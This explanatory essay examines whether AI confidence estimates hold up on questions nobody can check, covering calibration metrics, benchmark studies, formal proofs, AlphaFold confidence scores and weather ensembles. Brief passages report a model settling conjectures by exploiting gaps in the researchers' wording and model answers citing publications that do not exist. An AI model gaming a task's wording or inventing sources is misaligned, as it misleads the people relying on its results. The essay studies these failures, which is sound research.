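# Can AI confidence estimates be trusted on questions humans cannot check?

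## What does it mean for a confidence estimate to be right?

A confidence estimate is a probability that an AI system attaches to one of its own answers. For example, a language model might name the author of a poem with 80% confidence, or an image classifier might label a scan with a confidence of 0.95. Researchers normally test these estimates against the ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the system. They give the system a few thousand questions with known answers and compare the share it gets right with its confidence. They can't do this for questions whose answers nobody knows, and people ask AI systems many such questions.

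The authorship of an old painting is one example. Art Recognition, a Swiss company, used AI to examine two pictures linked to Jan van Eyck, who died in 1441. It concluded that the one in Philadelphia was "91% negative" and the one in Turin "86% negative", according to a Guardian report quoted by Busiakiewicz (2026) in *AI on Van Eyck*. The same company put the chance that a "Lute Player" at Badminton House in Britain is a genuine Caravaggio at almost 86%, although, as Holland reported for CNN, art historians have long agreed that it is a copy. Scholars can dispute these percentages, but they cannot score them against a known answer, because nobody alive saw either painter at work.

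Confidence estimates can be right as a pattern across many questions, but a single estimate cannot be right in the way an answer can, even when the answer is known. A perfect record of van Eyck's workshop would show whether he painted the Philadelphia picture, but neither a yes nor a no would match an estimate of 91%.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usual standard is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is usually illustrated with weather forecasts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of increasing strictness. The weakest requires a forecaster's average probability of rain to match the share of days on which it rained. A stricter version requires the same match on the days when the forecast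 exceeded some threshold. The statistician Philip Dawid required a match at every value, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, for example.

Expected calibration error turns this into one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into bands by confidence, measures the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

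ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and N is the total.

Suppose that it rains on 30% of days, and every evening a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain for the next day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because the forecast matches how often it rains, but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a language model can likewise reach an expected calibration error of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

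A forecaster who always says 30% lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the size of the numbers. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For forecasts of rain, the comparison is between a random wet day and a random dry one. The 30% forecaster gives both days the same number, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes another forecaster, who has a crystal ball, always says 0% or 100%, and is never wrong. Her AUROC is 1, though both forecasters have an expected calibration error of zero.

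In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found the opposite combination, a useful ordering with inaccurate probabilities, in research mathematics. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, along with its probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, and the team had every solution written out in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. After the team removed conjectures that someone had already solved or whose wording was faulty, 87 remained.

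| Stated chance of solving | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The stated chances averaged 61.7%, but the model solved only nine conjectures, or 10.3%. The weighted average of the gaps in the five bands, called the expected calibration error, is 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a solved conjecture had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A mathematician could have used the list to decide where to start, but should not have believed the percentages. The evidence for overconfidence is strong, while the evidence for the ordering is fairly weak, because the model solved only nine conjectures and several of them were solved by the same argument.

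Stated percentages often don't match how often answers are correct, so some researchers measure only whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason. This is enough for ranking answers, but someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer also needs the percentage to be close to the actual chance that it is correct.

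### The Brier score

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. An answer given 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. On the 87 conjectures the model scored 0.351, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09, even though it would not have distinguished one conjecture from another.

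The squaring has a purpose. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the reported one. With probability q the event happens and costs (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and costs p². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the expected loss is lowest at the true probability. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome does best, in expectation, by reporting the probability it actually believes. The absolute difference |p − y| is simpler but lacks this property. If the true probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Expected calibration error is not proper either, because a model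 can push it towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy every time, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

The Brier score equals the squared calibration error of the bands, minus the "resolution" (how far the bands' success rates spread around the overall rate), plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. The 30% forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.21. The crystal ball has a resolution of 0.21, which brings its score down to zero. In practice, confidence signals with similar calibration can differ in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals with expected calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. The signal based on consensus in the model's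 behaviour had more than double the resolution of confidence expressed in words. The three signals did not cover quite the same questions, so the comparison is rough.

Any number between 0 and 1 can go into these formulas. Stated confidence is the confidence a model gives in words or numbers when asked. Internal confidence is what an investigator infers from the model's output probabilities, repeated sampling or internal activations. Either can be well calibrated while the other is not, so an evaluation has to specify which one it scored. Developers often don't publish calibration results for either kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

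### Why one answer is never enough

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so no single answer can show it. The one conjecture to which the model gave a 90% chance stayed unsolved, but that is very weak evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster fails on one in ten such problems. The whole list gives much stronger evidence. The stated chances added up to about 54 solutions, and if the outcomes were independent, a calibrated model would end up with nine or fewer, as this one did, about once in a trillion trillion attempts.

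*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so the chance of rain on any given day is either 100% or zero. The weather records of the two worlds look alike, so no amount of rainfall data could show whether the true probability of rain last Tuesday was 50%.

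Someone also has to choose the set of cases, and the choice can change whether a confidence estimate counts as right. The Philadelphia painting could be grouped with all the pictures the software has judged, with fifteenth-century paintings, or with the much smaller group of pictures that scholars disagree about. The software might be right nine times in ten on the first group and no better than chance on the last. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid describes a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster always says 50%. The forecasts are calibrated over the year but not over the odd-numbered days alone, when it always rains.

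People could spot the pattern on odd-numbered days because they had weather records for those days. Roth and colleagues prove a more hopeful result that also depends on recorded outcomes. When two models disagree substantially on many cases, we can find a large group of cases for which their average predictions differ. The observed average for that group then shows that at least one model is wrong. Correcting that model and repeating the process brings the two models close to agreement. But some groups have no recorded outcomes, so this method can't settle disagreements about them.

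### The gap between checked and unchecked questions

A hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence. The correct answers to 900 of them are known to somebody, so we call these checked and the other 100 unchecked. The model is right on 810 of the checked questions, exactly 90%, and on 60 of the unchecked ones, or 60%.

The evaluator can check only the 900 questions, where the model looks perfectly calibrated on every available test. Its accuracy equals its confidence, so the expected calibration error is zero, and its Brier score of 0.09 is the best possible when all 900 answers get the same confidence. On the other 100 questions, confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 points and the Brier score is 0.33, but the evaluator can't measure either. Even if the evaluator later learned all the answers, pooling them would hide most of this error, because 870 correct out of 1,000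 is only 3 points below the stated 90%.

If the evaluator could check twenty answers drawn at random from the unchecked hundred, about 12 would be right, where calibration calls for 18. A calibrated model would fall that far short less than once in a thousand tries. But the evaluator cannot check any of the hundred, so they cannot distinguish this model from one with the same 900 results and 90 right out of the remaining 100.

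Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Even an evaluator who knows everything about the checked questions, including the answers, and everything about the unchecked ones except the answers can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the unchecked questions only if some assumption determines how those questions relate to their correct answers. Collecting more questions without answers does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that they show more precisely what people are asking but provide no more information about the correct answers.

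*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) extends the argument to any signal a model produces about itself, and to the verdicts of a second model acting as judge. A calibrated model and a miscalibrated one can produce the same signals, so an estimate of calibration error made without ground truth must be badly wrong for at least one of them. The proof covers the worst case, where nothing ties the signals to the truth, so Wang overstates the result in saying that self-evaluation yields "zero information" about calibration. In Wang's tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but confidence was mostly a poor guide to the size of the calibration gap.

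Any estimate of accuracy on the unchecked questions therefore depends on an assumption linking them to the checked ones. A common assumption, called covariate shift, is that a given type of question has the same correct answers, in the same proportions, in both sets, and only the mix of types differs. The evaluator can then reweight the checked results to match the unchecked mix. Garg and colleagues also built a practical estimator, which finds the confidence threshold at which the share of checked answers above it equals the share of checked answers that are correct. The share of unchecked answers above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy. On a range of image and text datasets, its predictions were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. This is evidence that such assumptions often hold, but the researchers could collect it only because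 they had the answers and set them aside. Reweighting also requires every type of unchecked question to appear among the checked ones. That isn't the case when questions go unchecked because they are harder than anything people can mark, and there a model's confidence may fall much less than its accuracy, as Wang and colleagues found in a reasoning model.

### Why questions go unchecked

Some questions can only be checked later, such as who will win an election in 2032 or what the sea level will be in 2060. Until then, an evaluator can wait or rely on the record for shorter forecasts. Open conjectures may also belong in this group. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, it was clear within weeks whether the model would solve a given conjecture, but 75 of the original 100 conjectures are still open. The conjectures that are resolved first are probably the easier ones, so a good record on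 them is weaker evidence about the rest.

Other questions have answers that are too hard or expensive to judge, such as whether a very long proof contains an error or whether a large program has a security flaw. Money, expertise or better tools can turn these into checked questions. People may call a question unknowable even when its answer can be checked. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes a category of "unknowable" questions, meant to be ones on which a model can only guess, but the benchmark has answers for them, and models were right far more often than their stated confidence of 25%.

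Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it, or whether a bank would have failed without its rescue. No amount of time or money can settle these questions, because the events that would answer them never happened. A randomised trial can establish recovery rates with and without the drug, and so test predictions about groups of patients, but it can't show whether a particular patient who took the drug would have recovered without it.

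Some questions may have no right answer, even in principle. Three of the 100 conjectures turned out not to pose a clear true-or-false question, which better wording might fix. But the question of which of two novels is greater may have no right answer however it is worded. If so, 90% confidence that one of them is greater has no frequency of correct answers to match.

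## Does calibration survive as questions get harder?

Many questions go unchecked because people find them too hard to judge. Evaluators can't measure calibration on those questions, but they can test whether it holds up on increasingly hard questions whose answers they know. Psychologists tried this on people decades ago. People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones (*Overconfidence over the lifespan*), which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

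### LifeEval

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in eleven language models. Across all question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where they answered 58.6% correctly on average. Most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. But logic puzzles differ from science trivia in many ways besides difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes.

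LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and estimates the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. A prediction for a man who has reached 80 will very probably be within 20 years, but a prediction based on sex alone will probably be off by more than a year, however good the model is.

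With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the probability of being right rose by about 82 points, while confidence rose by only 46.

Models varied widely around that average. The team fitted a line to each model's overconfidence as difficulty rose. A slope of 0 means confidence falls in step with the chance of being right, and a slope near 1 means it hardly falls at all. The six chat models had an average slope of 0.73. Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996, and its confidence averaged about 80% on a test where even perfect guesses would be right 57% of the time. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17, and DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05.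 All eleven models are now old, but today's leading models also reason, so the lower slopes are probably a better guide to them.

LifeEval makes calibration easier in one respect, because the difficulty is visible in the question. One year is clearly a narrower target than twenty, whereas a hard exam question may look just like an easy one. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their ratings had little relation to their success.

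### Regression to the mean

The hard-easy effect may be weak evidence of how a forecaster thinks. Suppose a forecaster has a 70% chance of getting each question right, knows it, and says 70% every time. On tests of ten questions, luck alone will produce some scores of 5 and some of 9. If the tests with scores of 5 are labeled hard and those with scores of 9 easy, the forecaster will appear overconfident by 20 percentage points on the hard tests and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones, even though 70% was the correct estimate for every question.

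Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives the general condition. Let d be the share of correct answers on a test and f the average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across many tests,

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

The hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between score and overconfidence, meaning that overconfidence falls as scores rise. The covariance is always negative when average confidence varies less from test to test than scores do. Merkle shows that almost any realistic judge meets this condition, including a perfect one and one who answers at random, and concludes that the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

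That argument is weaker against LifeEval. Michael and colleagues set the difficulty in advance from the life tables and scored each guess by its actual probability of being right, so the results don't depend on lucky or unlucky tests. A perfectly calibrated model would show no effect on LifeEval, and DeepSeek-R1 came close.

A subtler kind of regression could still be at work, and Michael and colleagues think this is the simplest explanation. A model that can only roughly judge how hard a question is will do best by keeping its confidence near its usual success rate. Suppose half of a model's questions are hard, with a 50% chance of success, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. If the model can't tell them apart, it should give every answer 70% confidence. It will then be perfectly calibrated across the whole set but 20 points overconfident on the hard half. This would mean the model has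 no overall bias towards overconfidence, but that doesn't help someone with a question nobody can check, because such questions are disproportionately hard.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known figures for confidence on very hard questions come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions by nearly a thousand subject experts. The eight models tested at its release scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, with calibration errors between 73% and 89%. (This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence band before averaging, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in expected calibration error.) GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy and the highest calibration error, because it was almost always confident in its answers and almost all of them were wrong.

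Those numbers are now history, partly because models improved and partly because many of the questions or answers were faulty. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 with subject experts. They confirmed 668 as they stood and corrected 1,143. They couldn't settle the remaining 689. They then ran recent models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections:

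| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

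The effect was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

Wrong answers in the key can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, and a fifth of the key's answers are wrong, then a fifth of the model's right answers will be marked wrong. Its measured accuracy drops to 64%, so it appears 16 points overconfident. A more accurate model has more right answers that can be mismarked. Faulty wording does less harm because a model can sometimes detect it and lower its confidence, but the question gives no sign that the key is wrong. When Zhai and colleagues repaired badly worded questions, the models' average confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 points.

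The corrected figures may make the models look slightly better than they are. Zhai and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. An error in the answer key is easier to spot when the models disagree with it than when they make the same mistake.

Question selection is a second source of apparent overconfidence, even with a perfect answer key. Phan and colleagues tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. If the examiner keeps only those 100, the model has 90% confidence and no correct answers on the resulting exam. Newer models that weren't used in the selection are less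 affected, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. Merkle recalls a similar objection to studies of people, that a quiz with too many trick questions will make anyone look overconfident.

The exam is a limited guide to calibration on questions people can't check. Its questions were chosen because models failed them. Questions people can't judge won't necessarily fool models, so the calibration errors in the table could be far too pessimistic for such questions. They could also be too optimistic, since every question on the exam is one that some expert could answer.

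### A hundred open conjectures

In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted that it would solve about 62% of 87 open conjectures in research mathematics, and it solved 10%. How much we can infer from this about calibration on hard questions depends on how the team chose the problems and exactly what the model was forecasting.

The team asked the model for 50 little-known problems and 50 of medium renown, and told it to include only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling within a session or two. The team excluded eight problems that had already been solved when the model gave its forecasts, six in published work and two by the model itself while compiling the list. It also excluded three problems that had no clear true-or-false reading and two for which the model found answers that exploited gaps in the team's wording. On the original hundred,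 the model would have 13 successes, and its Brier score and AUROC would each change by only 0.005.

The forecasts estimate the model's chance of solving a problem, by proof or by counterexample, rather than the chance that the conjecture is true. For example, the model gave itself a 55% chance on a conjecture that would limit the area of certain surfaces, and it succeeded by constructing surfaces that break the limit. The two probabilities can differ widely, since a mathematician may be nearly certain that a conjecture is true and still see almost no chance of proving it. Because the forecasts were about the model's own success, the team could score all of them within weeks, although most of the conjectures are still open. The study therefore measures how well a model predicts its own success, and leaves open whether its beliefs about unsolved mathematics are calibrated.

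The 50% cut-off also biases the result towards overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each conjecture in a field, and its estimates are 10%, 30% and 50% equally often. Its average estimate is exactly right. But a list restricted to estimates of 50% or more will contain only overestimates, and the model will solve 30% of the conjectures on it. The request for a full hundred may have made this worse by encouraging the model to raise doubtful estimates to 50% or more; 42 of the 87 forecasts lie between 50% and 59%. Still, selection can't be the whole explanation, because if a model's 50% forecasts came true half the time, a list of them would show no overconfidence. The study can't show whether the model would have been accurate when it gave a problem a 5% chance.

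Results on ordinary programming tasks, which the models did not choose, support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline tasks from a set chosen so that they could solve half, and they saw the outcomes of those they accepted. Some became less overconfident, but all continued to predict success more than half the time.

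Khaitan and colleagues report that the model went wrong on the conjectures by repeatedly mistaking a plausible reduction (a way of turning the problem into a simpler one) for most of a proof. It reduced the problem with a 90% forecast to a set of inequalities that it couldn't establish. It reduced one with an 85% forecast to finding the signs of two expressions, and got no further. This seems to be a particular hazard of hard questions, where the remaining step can contain all the difficulty.

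The ordering deserves less trust than the AUROC of 0.714 suggests. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. But eight of its nine successes came from the little-known half of the list. When the team resampled the data in groups of related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected from chance. The team also doesn't report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked harder on those it thought promising, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling.

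### Proof as ground truth

The team could count nine solutions with some assurance because a computer had checked them. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the proof's stated assumptions. A formal proof therefore lets people check answers to questions of this kind without trusting the model that wrote it or even understanding the argument.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, applied this to 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Another team had already written the conjectures out in Lean. A model could submit a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%. On a random subset of 100, with $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44. Trusting these results requires trusting only the core of Lean, a program that compares each proof with the original statement,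 and the isolation of the machines that ran the checks.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. Two of the answers that Khaitan and colleagues threw out were proofs of statements they had not intended. In one, their wording allowed a parameter to be zero, which makes the conjecture's equation impose no condition. In the other, they had left out a technical requirement. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, because each proved the statement as written. To catch such errors, the team had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original. This found two errors in an early draft, but it makes the ground truth depend partly on a model's judgment again. Adamczewski did not recheck the 492 statements and thinks some are probably wrong, though conjectures about whole numbers are easier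 to translate than most.

Several of the nine solutions also assume known results from geometric analysis, because Lean's shared library does not yet contain much of that field. A reader must confirm that those results establish what the proof needs. People must also judge whether a conjecture was worth settling. For 47% of the conjectures in OEIS Open, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

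A failed search for a proof does not establish whether a conjecture is true, which also limits this way of testing calibration. If a model had given a probability that each of the 492 conjectures was true, an evaluator could score only the probabilities for the 147 it solved. The other 345, which are probably harder, would stay unchecked.

### Testing the checkers on stand-ins

Most hard questions can't be put into Lean. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from mathematics to history and science fiction. They started with about three million unanswered posts and kept those that had gone at least two years without an answer despite attracting readers and votes, and that models and human reviewers judged clear and difficult. To screen models' answers, they built "validators", procedures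 in which language models look for errors in an answer without knowing the correct one.

The unsolved questions have no known answers to test the validators against, so the team used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam as a stand-in and hid the answers from the validators. The team had some reason to hope the validators would work, because OpenAI's o3 answered only about 20% of such questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. The team saw much the same pattern when it tried the validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers.

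The best validator on the stand-in was 85.4% accurate. The published figures imply that about 65 of the 500 answers were right, so a validator that rejected everything would have scored 87%. A more useful measure is the share of accepted answers that were right, which was 40% (16 of 40). Simpler validators did worse and overrated answers from their own model or related ones. Different validators also ranked the same models in different orders.

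Nie and colleagues used a validator that was somewhat cheaper to run for the unsolved questions. On the stand-in, 31% of the answers it accepted had been right. It accepted answers to 144 of the unsolved questions. Human reviewers managed to check 91 of these and found 10 (11%) correct. A common fault was citing a publication that did not exist.

The fall from 31% to 11% could have happened even if the validator worked just as well on the unsolved questions. On the stand-in, it passed about a third of the right answers and a ninth of the wrong ones. If it passed answers to the unsolved questions at the same rates, but only 4% of those answers were right instead of 13%, then about 11% of the ones it passed would be right. Users care about this last figure, and it can fall by two thirds without any change in how well the validator tells right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is rough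 because the reviewers checked only the answers they were able to.

### Why some link has to be assumed

The same ambiguity rules out any general method for estimating accuracy on unchecked questions from accuracy on checked ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 checked answers are right, and that a validator passes 100 of the right answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, or 18% overall. If it then passes 12% of a set of unchecked answers, that drop alone does not determine how many of them are right.

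One could assume that a passed answer is as likely to be right as before (100 in 180), and likewise a rejected one (100 in 820). Then about 17% of the unchecked answers are right. Or one could assume that the validator still passes half of all right answers and a tenth of all wrong ones. Then the share that are right must be 5%, because

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.12

The first assumption is covariate shift. The second is label shift, in which the proportion of right answers changes but right and wrong answers each look the same as before. Both assumptions fit everything the evaluator has seen. Garg and colleagues use an example of this type to prove that any method that estimates accuracy correctly under one assumption will get it wrong under the other, so no single method can work in every case.

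An evaluator therefore has to argue on other grounds for a link between accuracy on checked and unchecked questions, and the evidence on difficulty helps show which links are plausible. The most convenient assumption is that answers given with 80% confidence are right equally often on both sets. But if the unchecked questions are harder and the model's confidence falls too slowly as difficulty rises, as it did for most chat models on LifeEval, the answers will be right less often than the record suggests. An evaluator could measure how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty and extrapolate past the hardest question that anyone can check. That requires a way to measure the difficulty of questions nobody can answer, and it assumes that overconfidence keeps growing at the same rate.

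## How well did the confidence of superhuman predictors hold up when it was checked?

In protein science, weather forecasting and the board game Go, AI systems outperform people or earlier methods and estimate their own reliability. Experiments, temperature readings and final scores later showed how accurate those estimates were. AlphaFold's confidence in its protein structures was a good guide to its errors, and the best AI weather models gave accurate odds even for record heat. But KataGo, a Go program, put its chance of winning near 100% in games it was about to lose.

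### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that usually folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence of residues. In a blind contest on structures that experimenters had not yet made public, it came close to experimental accuracy on most targets, which earlier methods rarely did (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024, *AlphaFold two years on*). Its public database holds more than 200 million predictions, most of which nobody will check, because determining one structure by experiment can take months.

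AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It is a prediction of the residue's score on the local distance difference test (LDDT), which measures how well the distances between neighbouring atoms match those in an experimental structure. DeepMind trained a separate part of the network, the confidence head, to make this prediction using known structures (Sarti and Cazals, 2026, *Fold or flop*). By convention, scores of 90 or more count as very high confidence, and scores below 70 as low.

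pLDDT is a forecast of a residue's accuracy score, so a pLDDT of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place. The nearest equivalent of calibration is for forecast scores to match actual scores on average. DeepMind found that pLDDT was as likely to be too low as too high, and that its correlation with the actual score was about 0.76.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data from 102 protein crystals. Crystallographers use the X-rays scattered by a crystal to map where its electrons are, fit a model of the atoms to the map, and deposit the model in a public archive. The team computed its own maps using AlphaFold's predictions but not the deposited models, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The predictions still had an average correlation of only 0.56 with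 the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited models.

The team then laid each prediction over the deposited model and measured the distance between matching residues in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). A position off by more than 2 or 3 Å is often of little use.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
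| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, ranks residues well, since errors grow steadily as the score falls. But one in ten of the residues with very high confidence was badly misplaced. Some of these mismatches arise because proteins are flexible, and 5% of residues differ by as much between two crystals of the same protein. Others are errors that pLDDT does not cover. It concerns local distances, so a whole section of a protein can have the right internal shape and a high score while sitting at the wrong angle to the rest. AlphaFold has a separate measure for that kind of error.

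Side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off the main chain, give a more local test. Terwilliger and colleagues moved AlphaFold's side chains onto the main chain of the deposited model, which removed any error in the position of the whole section. Among residues with confidence scores of 70 or more, 20% of the side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% clearly conflicted with the map. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. During development, DeepMind had estimated that about 7% of side chains would be wrong at scores over 90, and 30% at scores from 70 to 90. For this mix of residues, those rates predict roughly 10% wrong, which is within the 7% to 20% range that the team found. DeepMind's estimates therefore held up on structures that appeared after AlphaFold's release.

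### Proteins that nobody has crystallised

The 102 crystals are a poor sample of proteins in general. A protein must hold a stable shape to crystallize, and AlphaFold is most confident about stable proteins. In the sample, 86% of residues had confidence scores over 90 and 2% had scores under 70, compared with 36% and 42% across all human proteins. The team started with 215 structures and kept only those with good maps. It built the maps with AlphaFold's help, so proteins that AlphaFold predicted badly were probably more likely to be excluded.

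About 13% of residues in the sample were off by more than 2 Å. Reweighting the sample to match the mix of confidence scores in human proteins would raise that figure to a little over 40%, if each confidence band has the same error rate in both. Most of that estimate depends on the error rate for scores below 70, which comes from very few residues.

Many low-scoring residues also belong to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, so no single predicted position could be right. A low score is appropriate there, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that a low score is one of the best available signs of disorder.

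AlphaFold's confidence scores can also be too low. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, searched human proteins for regions that scored below 70 but were packed like normal folded protein. Two such regions, one with a low score and one with a very low score, came from proteins that help cells start making other proteins. Both closely matched a structure solved by electron microscopy. The team wanted to know how often this happens, but searching for experimental structures was "largely an exercise in frustration", because the proteins that are easy to study in the laboratory are mostly those AlphaFold already scores highly. Some of the low-scoring regions may fold only under certain conditions, such as when they bind to another molecule.

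High confidence scores can be wrong in ways that crystal structures rarely reveal. Sarti and Cazals describe physically implausible helices of 100 to 300 residues, often with sharp bends, that frequently have pLDDT scores above 70. They built a second score to catch these helices, but had no reliable set of right and wrong structures to test it on. Instead, they measured how often it disagreed with pLDDT, which does not establish which score is right.

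### Weather

Weather forecasters learn whether they were right within days. To express uncertainty they use an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time that differ in their starting conditions or in random choices along the way. If 15 of 50 members put tomorrow's temperature above 35°C, the forecast chance is 30%. The spread of an ensemble is how much its members differ, and the spread-skill ratio compares it with the error of their average:

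SSR = √(average variance of the members / average squared error of the ensemble mean)

Evaluators usually add a small correction for the number of members. A ratio of 1 means the members differ about as much as the average forecast misses by. A ratio below 1 usually means the members are too close together, so the forecast is overconfident.

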